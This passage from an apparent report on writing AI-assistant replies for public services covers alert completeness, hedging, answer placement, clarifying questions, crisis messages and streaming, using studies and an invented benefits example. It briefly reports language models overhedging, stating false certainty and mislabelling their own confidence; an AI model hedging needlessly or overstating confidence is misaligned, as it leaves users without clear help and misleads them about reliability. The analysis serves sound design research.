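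Researchers in this field call an alert complete if it gives its source, the hazard, the location, the time and what people should do. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the alerts examined included all five. In slides Olson presented under the same title, covering 6,080 alerts, 2.9% of the 90-character alerts were complete, compared with 21.1% of the 360-character ones. The comparison does not measure what readers understood. It suggests that a tight limit leads officials to leave out necessary facts, but that extra room is not enough, since nearly four in five of the longer alerts were still incomplete.

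Alerts of similar length can also differ in quality. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared alerts in a standard format with those officials normally send. People who received the standard format reported better understanding, believed the alert more and felt more able to protect themselves. The standard format did better even than ordinary alerts that were already complete.

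*Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) reports an experiment with 973 participants from New York City. Three sample alerts in the slides, all about a police incident, run from 174 to 220 characters, so content and wording are more likely than length to explain any differences in participants' responses. The format had no detectable effect on whether people felt able to decide what to do.

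Other experiments have changed one part of an alert at a time. *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts* describes an experiment in which 579 residents of Sacramento understood alerts better when the alerts named the hazard and its signs. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed each of the five parts in turn from alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release. The effect depended on the missing part and the hazard. Developers of an assistant should likewise expect the necessary facts to vary with the question, so a single word limit for all answers is a poor rule.

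Longer messages help only up to a point. Researchers at START, an American research consortium, found that 280-character alerts did better than shorter ones on people's stated understanding and intention to comply. But START's *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety* reports that some members of the researchers' focus groups called 1,380-character messages "too long". A message of that length has about 230 words, almost exactly as many as the buried reply.

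People may also forget a complete message. Baruch and Still (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Memory for Wireless Emergency Alerts*, showed students a 360-character tornado alert for 15 seconds, mostly as an interruption to a card game. Students who saw it once gave 22% correct answers to two questions about it, compared with 46% for those who saw it three times. The analysis included only 35 students, and the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers combined two of the three groups.

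If the result is real, repetition can help when minutes pass between showings. An assistant could remind a claimant of the deadline later in the conversation. Stating it twice in one reply is different, because the reader can look back at the first mention.

### Exceptions that apply to the reader

The answer about the refused benefit would fit in an old 90-character alert:

> You can challenge this. Your form must reach the DWP within one month. See GOV.UK.

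This version has 82 characters and is easy to read. But it does not explain when the month begins, and it leaves out the rule on late requests, which takes up 24 words of the direct reply.

Whether those 24 words are worth including depends on how many readers they help and how much they hinder the others. Suppose 90% of the people still within the month would understand the deadline from a reply without the exception. Suppose also that the association in the tutoring study was causal, so that 100 extra words would lower the odds of understanding by 20%. Adding the 24 words would then lower the odds by about 5%, and the share who understand would fall from 90% to 89.5%.

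If the exception leads half of late readers to make a request they would otherwise have given up on, it is worth including when more than about one reader in 100 is late. This assumes that a missed deadline and an abandoned late request are equally harmful, and all the figures except the 20% are invented. Still, they illustrate why cutting a common exception to save a few words usually does more harm than good. However, twenty exceptions of this length would add 480 words, and if each applied to one reader in 1,000, the reply would harm more people than it helped.

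The ODI's announcement gives examples of a model overlooking a condition. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. Correct responses could have been short in both cases. For the charity, one question about its legal form would have been more useful than a list of every deadline.

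Asking first can therefore make an answer shorter and more complete. Once the claimant has given the date on the decision letter, the assistant can leave out the rule on late requests if there is plenty of time, or put it first if the month has passed. This works only if people notice the question and answer it correctly, and participants in Sayres and colleagues' second round often did not. When the assistant does not know the date, it is safer to include the rule on late requests.

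A developer could also split a long answer into parts. In the tsunami study, the 11 short messages did about as well as the single long one, with an average understanding of 4.82 compared with 4.95, but participants received all 11 without having to ask. If an assistant gives a short answer and waits for the user to request the exceptions, a claimant who does not know that exceptions exist may never ask. People with weaker communicative skills also tend to ask fewer questions. The original reply should therefore include any condition that changes the reader's next step, though details that only satisfy curiosity can wait for a follow-up question.

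## Hedges, disclaimers and referrals

Developers cannot tell which conditions a reply has to keep by searching it for words like "may". In "The DWP may accept a late request", the word shows that an official has yet to decide. In "You may wish to speak to an adviser", it only makes a suggestion more polite. A model told to avoid "may" would probably drop the information along with the politeness, and one told to be cautious would probably add more of both uses.

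### Five kinds of qualification

Most qualifications in an assistant's reply belong to one of five kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real uncertainty | Marks something that nobody can know yet, or that the assistant does not know | "The DWP may accept a late request" |
| Condition of eligibility | Limits a statement to certain people or cases | "if there is a good reason for the delay" |
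| General disclaimer | Describes the whole reply in words that would fit any question | "this is general information" |
| Referral | Points the reader to another person or service | "speak to an adviser" |
| Softened instruction | Makes a necessary step sound optional, or a settled rule sound doubtful | "People generally use form CRMR1" |

The opening and last paragraph of the buried reply about the refused disability benefit contain all five. In this copy, a label follows each qualification:

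> **Please note that this is general information and not legal or benefits advice, and that the right course may depend on your circumstances** (*disclaimer*).
>
> The first stage is free and is officially called mandatory reconsideration, which means the DWP looks at its decision again. People **generally** (*softened instruction*) use form CRMR1 from GOV.UK or write a letter explaining why they disagree, although it **may also be possible to** (*softened instruction*) phone and then follow up with a letter. The DWP **may** (*real uncertainty*) accept a late request **if there is a good reason for the delay** (*condition*), such as a hospital stay, but **in most cases** (*condition*) the form or letter **would need to** (*softened instruction*) reach it within one month of the date on the decision letter. **You may also wish to speak to an adviser about your situation** (*referral*).

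To decide what can go, a developer can ask whether the sentence would be false without the qualification, and whether any reader would then act differently. The "may" before "accept" and the words about a good reason have to stay. Without them, the reply would promise that the DWP accepts every late request, and a claimant might put off sending the form. "In most cases" refers to the same exception again, so one mention is enough. The disclaimer, the referral and the softening can all go:

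> The first stage is called mandatory reconsideration. It is free, and the DWP looks at its decision again. You can ask for it using form CRMR1 from GOV.UK or a letter explaining why you disagree. You can also phone and then follow up with a letter. Your form or letter must reach the DWP within one month of the date on the decision letter, though the DWP may accept a late request if there is a good reason, such as a hospital stay.

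This edit shortens the two passages from 127 words to 82, and every rule in them is still correct. The deadline still comes last because the edit changes only the hedging.

Some disclaimers and referrals become useful once they are specific. The disclaimer "I have not seen your decision letter" would give the claimant a reason to check the date on it, and a referral could name an advice service. Conditions can also be too vague. A reader cannot tell whether the warning in the middle of the buried reply, "some decisions may follow a different route", applies to their own decision.

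### Numbers, words and trust

Developers may worry that readers will stop trusting an assistant that admits to any uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar worry about official statistics in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one experiment, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

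Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The average reader who saw the sentence trusted the number less than about 71% of people who saw no mention of uncertainty did. The sentence also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly lowered it.

The sentence also gave readers less information than the range, which showed that the figure was unlikely to be wrong by more than 5%. "Somewhat higher or lower" left them to guess how large the error could be, so they may have reasonably trusted the number less. Changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot" made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. Adding only "estimated" before the figure had no detectable effect, so a single hedging word may only lengthen the sentence.

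The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions. Readers who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered the rate less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but did not trust it measurably less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people. Showing a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

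If the government publishes waiting times, an assistant could replace "You may have to wait some time for a decision" with a range, such as "Most people wait between six and ten weeks" (these figures are invented). But ranges can confuse people. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths. A confidence interval on the graph confused the less-educated groups and lowered their trust, while the more-educated groups were more accepting of it. A sentence with two numbers is easier to read than a graph, but developers should still test it with people who read poorly.

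People wrote all these texts, and the readers did not have to make any decisions. A claimant who distrusts a deadline may miss it, which is more serious than doubting an unemployment figure.

### When the assistant may be wrong

A waiting time can itself be uncertain, but an assistant can also be unsure whether its answer is right. People respond strongly to first-person expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably received only about 25 responses, but the gap between 4% and 92% is far too large to be due to chance.

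*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether expressions of doubt help people avoid mistakes. In September 2023, 404 American online workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most saw replies that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from an AI search engine. Four of the eight replies were wrong. For two of the groups, a random half of the replies opened with an expression of doubt.

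| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges, which are closer to the style of official guidance, had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI and mostly searched the internet.

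Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the table can also be used to estimate how often people accepted right and wrong answers. They appear to have accepted about 67% of wrong answers when the AI didn't hedge and 52% when it hedged in the first person, and nearly all the right answers in both cases. These figures are approximate because the published averages come from a statistical model. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain to fewer people accepting wrong answers.

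The hedges could not have shown people which answers were wrong, because the researchers placed them at random. They probably made people warier of the whole system. In the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on replies without a hedge (73.6%) as on replies with one (75.7%). People in that group were also less willing to use the system again.

General wariness is useful when half the answers are wrong, but it can do harm when most are right. An assistant with 90% accuracy gives nine correct answers for every wrong one. Suppose hedging stops 15 in 100 readers from accepting a wrong answer, as in the rough estimate above. If rejecting a correct answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, hedging does more harm than good once it also stops more than about two in 100 readers from accepting a correct answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could check a doubtful answer by following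 links or searching, and they searched more often when a reply opened with "I'm not sure", but a frightened claimant reading on a phone may give up instead.

#### Confidence and longer explanations

A hedge is more useful if it appears only when the answer is doubtful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studies how well people can judge from a model's explanations whether its answers are doubtful. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine (2025). In it, 301 American adults read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

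The models' explanations did not convey useful information the models had about whether their answers were right. The researchers measured the internal probability each model assigned to its answer. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked such pairs correctly only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the exam questions, these readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

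In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the explanations' length and stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had nine words and gave no reasons. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked 54% of pairs correctly with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word ones. If the same holds for public services, the extra length of a long, hedged reply may partly offset the effect of its hedges.

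The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, people were better at judging the models' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not get more of the exam questions right when they had to answer them themselves, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell a person what the right answer is.

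People therefore also need to know what to do about a doubtful answer. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that links each questionable passage in a long reply to an explanation and a choice of responses. In a test with 18 people, the tool helped them check replies more efficiently and with less effort than ordinary confidence markers did. An assistant could do something similar in one sentence, such as "I'm not sure this deadline applies to you, so phone the number on your decision letter today." The test was small, and its participants were asked to check a text, which a claimant may not think to do.

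### Firm instructions in an emergency

The studies so far involved calm people. Emergency calls provide the closest evidence on how people in distress respond to softened instructions. When someone's heart stops, the person who phones for an ambulance may have to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *‘We're going to do CPR’* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) analysed 424 such calls and compared the words call-takers used to introduce CPR.

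| Call-taker's wording | Callers who agreed to start CPR |
|---|---|
| "Do you want to do CPR?" | 43% |
| "We need to do CPR" | 84% |
| "We are going to do CPR" | 97% |

The differences are large, but an observational study cannot show that the wording caused them, because the call-takers chose their words during the call. A call-taker may have asked "Do you want to?" because the caller had hesitated. More experienced call-takers may also have used firmer wording and been better at calming people.

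Some callers had stronger reasons to refuse than others, which could explain part of the 54-percentage-point gap in agreement between "We are going to" and "Do you want to?" *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review, reports that the caller says the patient is already dead in about 20% of cardiac arrest calls. The refusal rate is 38% for these callers and 10% for the rest. Suppose the same rates applied to the calls that Riou and colleagues studied, and wording had no effect. Even if every caller asked "Do you want to?" believed the patient was dead and no caller told "We are going to" did, agreement would be 62% and 90%, a gap of only 28 points. Wording may well account for part of the remaining 26 points, but so may other differences between the calls.

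An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning shifts of call-takers to different scripts. It could also test whether firm wording helps the most distressed callers more than others. Researchers can estimate distress from recordings, as in *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state*. The observers agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), though their ratings were subjective.

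The call-takers could ask again when a caller refused to start CPR, but an assistant cannot do this once the user has closed the chat. In 66 of the calls, the caller at first refused, and in 25 of these the call-taker changed the caller's mind by asking again.

An assistant also should not copy the firmest phrase in every situation. CPR is almost always right for someone whose heart has stopped, so there is little reason to present it as a choice. But a person who already receives part of a benefit could lose money by challenging the decision, so the choice should be theirs. "We are going to challenge this decision" takes that choice away, whereas "If you want to challenge this decision, your form must arrive within one month" keeps it open and is still firm about the deadline.

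### How much language models hedge

Language models can hedge more than the professionals who answer the same questions. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 845 user questions that licensed therapists had answered on a public website, put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama without special instructions, and compared the models' replies with the therapists'. The table shows how often a randomly chosen reply from each model would exceed a randomly chosen therapist's reply on each measure. The percentages are derived from the paper's effect sizes, with ties counted as half.

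| Model's reply was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 98% | 83% | 98% |
| More hedged | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| Harder to read, by a readability formula | 81% | 79% | 86% |

The study's results show that the models' replies were less readable, although its abstract describes them as more readable. The researchers counted hedging expressions such as "possibly" and "it depends" without adjusting for length, and longer replies have more room for them. Llama's replies were nearly always longer than the therapists' but only somewhat more hedged, so Llama may have hedged less per word.

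Even so, both the public and therapists generally rated the models' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The researchers had shown a sample of the answers to 150 members of the public and 23 therapists without saying that a model had written some of them. About three-quarters of the public participants still said they would rather get help from a human therapist.

The replies may have been clearer, whatever their readability scores. But nobody tested whether readers understood them, and the raters had not asked the questions.

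#### A recommendation that a clinician could not find

Even an expert can find a hedged recommendation hard to recognise. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave written medical cases to small open models. Two larger language models then judged how urgently each reply told the patient to seek care. A clinician on the research team read 16 of the replies without knowing the judges' verdicts or the correct answers.

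In one of these cases, the patient needed emergency care. Both language models classified the reply as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The clinician found no definite recommendation in it and noted that the patient needed an urgent one. The reply was wrong on either reading, but a patient who understood it as the clinician did would not even have known to see a doctor that week. The case shows that a developer who checks replies only with a language model may count advice as given when a person would not find it. It does not show how often this happens, since the clinician and the models agreed on most of the other replies.

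Replies that depended on a clear condition did better. One told a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure to go to hospital immediately if the reading was above 180/120, to visit a clinic the same or next day if it was between 140 and 180, and to see a doctor within two weeks if it was lower. The clinician reviewed four such conditional replies and judged three appropriate. The blood pressure advice works for a patient who has a monitor, but a patient without one also needs to know what to do.

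### The danger of false certainty

Models add many hedges to their replies but often fail to indicate when they lack the answer. The models in the CitizenQuery-UK benchmark, for example, seldom declined to answer. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football results. Both groups tended to overestimate their performance, and the models did not appear to detect their own mistakes.

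Readers cannot tell which replies to doubt if every reply carries the same warning. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of its answers right, and adds "I may be wrong" to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The warning will then appear on 17% of replies. Almost half of those replies will be wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest. GOV.UK Chat's reminder to check its sources comes with every answer, so it cannot help readers identify the answers that most need checking.

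Models are also poor at putting some kinds of uncertainty into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities for events such as floods. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. A score of 1 meant a model used the full range of phrases and always kept them in the right order. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine, scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. On certainty, all the models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. GPT-5.4's certainty score rose to only 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty differently.

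A developer should therefore not rely on a model to choose its own expressions of doubt. It may be safer to fix the wording in advance and set the confidence level at which each phrase appears, much as Steyvers and colleagues matched phrases to the models' internal probabilities.

Jackson and others (2025), cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user's words sounded anxious. But a frightened claimant who asks whether a late request will succeed needs to know that it might fail, because they may have to make other plans for the rent.

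A model instructed to be direct might turn "The DWP may accept a late request if there is a good reason" into "The DWP will accept a late request if you have a good reason". The new sentence is easier to read, but it is false, because the DWP decides whether the reason is good enough. Someone who believes it may wait another week before sending the form.

An assistant that retrieves official guidance can avoid this error by comparing each qualification in its draft with the passage it came from. The reply should keep any limits the passage places on a rule and add no hedges that the passage lacks. When none of the retrieved passages answers the question, the assistant should say so and suggest a next step: "I could not find the time limit for your benefit. Your decision letter should give it, so please check the letter today."

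## Where the main answer stands in a reply

Removing the hedges from the reply with the buried deadline does not move the deadline nearer the start, so a developer has to do that separately. To check placement across thousands of replies, the developer also needs a way to measure it.

### Measuring placement

The simplest measure is the number of words before the decision-critical statement. In the direct reply the count is zero, because the first sentence gives both the step and its deadline. The buried reply mentions a challenge early, names the form much later and gives the deadline after that. A claimant needs all of these facts to act in time, so the count should run to the start of the last one. The deadline statement begins "in most cases the form or letter would need to reach it", after 196 words.

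A second measure is whether the main answer is visible on a phone without scrolling, which a word count doesn't show. Suppose the screen fits 20 lines of the reply, with 40 characters per line and a blank line between paragraphs.

| | Direct reply | Buried reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words before the deadline statement | 0 | 196 |
| Line on which the first-stage deadline appears | 4 | 35 |
| Visible without scrolling | Yes | No |

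The only deadline on the first screen of the buried reply is the tribunal's, on line 17.

The result also depends on the app and its settings. Someone with poor sight who doubles the text size might get ten lines of 20 characters, and the first sentence of the direct reply would fill all ten. Some chat apps jump to the end of a long reply. On the 20-line screen, this would show the right deadline in the buried reply and hide the tribunal's deadline. Developers therefore have to measure what users can see in the real app, at more than one text size.

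### The evidence for "essential information first"

In their review of patient decision aids, McCaffery and colleagues list "presenting essential information by itself or first" among the design features that improved comprehension for people with lower health literacy in at least one study. The phrase combines two different changes, deleting everything else or keeping everything and moving the essential information to the start, so it does not directly support putting the answer first.

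McCaffery and colleagues drew on a larger review, *Health Literacy Interventions and Outcomes* (Berkman, Sheridan and Donahue, 2011), which lists the two changes separately but cites the same study for both. The review gives a hospital's death rate as an example of essential information and patient satisfaction as an example of a distraction. It rates the evidence on single design features as low or insufficient. AHRQ, the US health research agency that supported the review, repeats both recommendations in a guide for clinicians, again with a low rating. All three publications base this advice on the same study.

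The details match an experiment in *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007). According to a conference summary by Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006), the team ran three experiments with 303 working-age adults, a convenience sample with a range of education levels. Participants chose between hospitals and answered questions about the information they had seen.

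*Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* (Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment on amount and order. Participants saw either five facts about the cost and quality of three hospitals or nine facts that included some unrelated to quality, and the facts were either ordered or unordered. *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act* (Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins, 2014) gives the number of general care beds as an example of an unrelated fact. Comparing the five-fact and nine-fact versions tests the effect of presenting essential information by itself, and comparing the two nine-fact versions tests the effect of presenting it first.

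People who saw less information understood the important facts better and more often chose a higher-quality hospital. The benefit was larger for people who were weaker with numbers. The 2006 summary doesn't mention order. Berkman and colleagues credit order with improving comprehension among people with low health literacy, but they do not give the size of the improvement in their summary. If each participant saw only one of three versions, each group had at most about 100 people. A comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points but would often miss a smaller one.

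The better hospital was also the most expensive, so someone who chose a cheaper one may have understood the information but cared more about price. Moving quality to the top could have changed what people valued as well as what they knew. A deadline does not raise this problem, because a claimant who wants to challenge a decision gains nothing by missing it. But someone who already receives part of a benefit can risk a lower award by challenging, and that risk should appear in the same sentence as the option to challenge.

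The benefit of deleting information is uncertain too. Zwijnenberg and colleagues gave 414 Dutch adults three, seven, eleven or fifteen facts about three hospitals. The amount had no effect on their choices, and 97% chose the best hospital. After adjustment for differences such as age and literacy, comprehension was slightly lower with seven facts than with three, but not with fifteen. Most participants read well, and the choice was easy because one hospital equalled or beat the others on every measure. The researchers did not vary the order of the information.

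#### Neighbouring facts and symbols

Placement includes how close related facts are to each other, as well as their order. Healthcare Innovation's *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer* reports an experiment in which people were 15 percent more likely to choose a high-value health plan when its quality rating appeared beside the cost rather than above it. People probably find two facts easier to combine when they are next to each other. A benefits answer should therefore put the deadline next to the action it limits and the date it runs from, as the direct reply does by putting all three in one sentence.

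A developer could leave the answer where it is and mark it with a coloured symbol. This may help if the symbol marks only one fact, but a symbol on every line doesn't show the reader where to look. In the study by Peters and colleagues that Berkman and colleagues cite on the order of information, traffic-light colours for death rates and symbols beside less important facts may have led people with low health literacy to make worse choices. Another experiment by Peters and colleagues had a better result when the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate.

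#### How far the evidence carries over

Participants in these experiments compared figures about hospitals or health plans. None had to find a deadline in a paragraph or faced a real crisis. The study behind the advice on order is almost 20 years old. The redesigned New York court summons, which reduced missed hearings, is closer to an answer about benefits, but its designers changed much more than the position of the date.

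The case for putting the answer first therefore depends mostly on the argument that everyone who starts reading a reply reaches its first sentence, while readers who stop early cannot act on a later sentence they never reached. Researchers could measure how many people this affects by placing the same statement at the start, middle or end of otherwise identical replies. If 99% of readers found it at the start and 95% at the end, they would need about 280 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

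### Questions that rest on a mistake

Putting the answer first does not always mean answering the question as the person asked it. Suppose a claimant whose benefit was refused last week asks, "Where do I send my tribunal appeal?" An assistant could open with the correct address, and the claimant would send the appeal too early. They first have to ask the DWP to look at its decision again, and the one-month limit for doing so is already running. The reply should start with that:

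> You need to ask the DWP to look at its decision again before you can appeal.

The same problem can arise when the literal answer is "yes". If the claimant asks, "Can I appeal to a tribunal?", the reply "Yes, once the DWP has reconsidered its decision" is true, but someone skimming it may read only the "Yes". Developers should therefore measure how early a reply gives the statement the reader needs, which may correct the question rather than answer it. An automatic check that only looks for a direct answer in the first sentence would pass a reply that opens with the tribunal's address and fail one that opens with the useful correction.

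### Answering first or asking first

Sometimes an assistant can't answer correctly without another fact. During the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, some people phrased questions in ways that it couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them received no answer. The Government Digital Service then enabled it to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. A clarifying question is clearly better than no answer, but the choice is harder when the assistant could give a general answer immediately.

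A clarifying question can also change how carefully people read the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Is That Clear?* (2026) with 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Half received a reply straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three replies of about 200 words, two of which broke a requirement the person had been given. For example, one reply recommended a door lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one.

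| | Reply straight away | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

After answering questions, people were more satisfied and spent less time on the reply. They accepted more correct replies, but also more faulty ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed (22 percentage points without questions, 24 with them), so the questions did not make people noticeably better at telling correct replies from faulty ones.

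Part of the increase was reasonable. Without the questions, the assistant guessed people's preferences at random, so some people had good reason to ask for changes to a reply that met every requirement. But participants who answered questions also accepted 60% of faulty replies when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. The random guessing cannot easily explain this difference. People seem to have checked less carefully where the assistant had just asked them what they wanted.

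A benefits assistant could cause the same problem. After a claimant types in the date on their letter, "Your form must arrive by 3 April" looks like an answer made for them, and they may not check it. "Within one month of 3 March, so by 3 April" would at least show them how the assistant reached the date. The participants in the experiment were calm, and most used AI daily or weekly, so a frightened claimant might check even less, or might be more suspicious.

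Often the assistant can answer and ask in the same short reply:

> Your form or letter must reach the DWP within one month of the date on your decision letter. What date is on the letter?

A claimant who closes the app at this point still has the deadline, and the question is hard to overlook because it comes last. This order works because the first sentence is useful whatever the date turns out to be. For the small charity that asks about its tax deadline, no opening sentence would be useful for every legal form, so the assistant should only ask which form the charity has.

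### Messages that suggest danger to life

Suppose a claimant writes, "They refused my PIP and I can't go on like this." The person may mean that they can't pay the rent, or that they are thinking of suicide. The helpline and the deadline now compete for first place. The helpline has the stronger claim, because the deadline can wait a few minutes and a risk to life may not. The reply could begin like this:

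> If you might hurt yourself, call 999 now. You can also phone Samaritans free on 116 123 at any time.

These two sentences take up three lines on the phone described earlier. If the direct reply follows after a blank line, the deadline it gives appears on line 8, so the person can see the two sentences and the deadline without scrolling.

An assistant can do more harm by replacing the answer with a helpline than by putting the helpline before the answer. Take an invented example of 10,000 messages about refused benefits, 50 of them from people in danger. A detector that catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 45 people in danger and 199 who are not. If flagged users receive only the helpline, the 199 people wrongly flagged lose the answer they asked for. If the answer follows the helpline, they read for about five seconds longer, though some may find the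 helpline upsetting. The people in danger also get the information about their benefit, and its refusal may be part of the reason for their despair.

If someone says they have already harmed themselves or are about to, the reply should contain only the instruction to call 999, because anything after it could delay the call. But if every reply about a refused benefit opened with a helpline, people would learn to skip a useful referral.

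### Reasoning before replying

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If a model must state its conclusion before it has had a chance to work through the problem, and that conclusion is wrong, the rest of the reply may support the error. This used to be a good reason to let a model explain first and conclude afterwards, even though the reader then had to get through the explanation to reach the answer.

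Many current models can write out their reasoning separately before they reply, often where the user cannot see it. In this reasoning, a model could compare the claimant's dates with the official guidance and work out that a tribunal appeal would be premature. The reply can then open with that conclusion, even though it came last in the reasoning. Developers can therefore ask for the answer first without giving up the reasoning that supports it.

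Reasoning, however, makes the user wait. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer in testing, which users found acceptable. The Government Digital Service explains that the newest models have been more powerful but slower, and that it prioritises accuracy over speed.

Poor placement can delay the reader much longer than this. At four words a second, a typical silent reading speed for an adult, a claimant needs 49 seconds to read the 196 words before the deadline in the buried reply, more than four times the average wait. A weak reader would need longer still, so a team that wants people to get answers faster may save them more time by putting the main answer earlier in the reply than by changing the model.

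### Streaming

The GOV.UK Chat team is considering streaming, which shows the first part of a reply while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked it in tests. Streaming lets people start reading sooner, but it can't remove the time a model spends reasoning before it replies.

GOV.UK Chat checks a complete draft before showing it to anyone. With streaming, a user could read the opening sentence before the model has written the last one, so the Government Digital Service expects to have to redesign some of its safety guardrails. It describes this as a substantial piece of work.

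Putting the answer first makes the problem more serious, because the reader sees the part they are most likely to act on before the system has checked it. If the first sentence gives the wrong deadline, a claimant may note it down and close the app before the check finds the error. An opening disclaimer would give the system time to check the rest, but it would make the reader wait through words they do not need.

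One solution is to check each sentence before showing it. The system could compare "Your form must arrive within one month" with the official guidance and release that sentence while the model writes the rest of the reply. But the sentence can be correct and still mislead if the reply never mentions late requests, and only a check of the whole reply would reveal that omission.

Developers could stream only low-risk answers. A person asking about a library's opening hours can watch the reply appear word by word. When someone asks about a refused benefit, the assistant can finish and check the whole reply before showing it, with the deadline at the top. A wait of about 11 seconds matters little when the claimant has a month to act.

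## How manner changes between versions, conversations and users

An assistant that usually puts the deadline at the top of its answer may not do so after a model update, late in a long conversation, or for someone who writes in a panic. Style drift is a change in how an assistant answers that nobody specified, whether between model versions, within a conversation or between users. A team that tests only one version, with one calm question per conversation, can miss all three kinds.

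### What counts as drift

Drift does not include changes of fact or deliberate changes of style. If the government gave claimants two months instead of one to challenge a decision, the assistant's answer should change. A team may also tell the model to use shorter sentences and then check that it does.

One update can combine restyling with drift. If a team asks for a warmer tone, the new replies may open with two sympathetic sentences that push the deadline from the first sentence to the third. The warmer tone is restyling, but the deadline's new position is drift because the team did not specify it. If the company that supplies the language model deliberately makes it chattier, longer answers about benefits are still drift for the government team that uses the model, because nobody specified them for the assistant.

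Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same question can differ even when nothing has changed. A change in the average length of hundreds of replies to the same questions is therefore much stronger evidence of drift than a single long reply.

### How training can reward length and caution

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it on preferences. People, or another language model following written rules, compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. A common formula links the scores of replies A and B to the chance that a rater prefers A:

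P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. The developers then adjust the original model so that its replies score higher.

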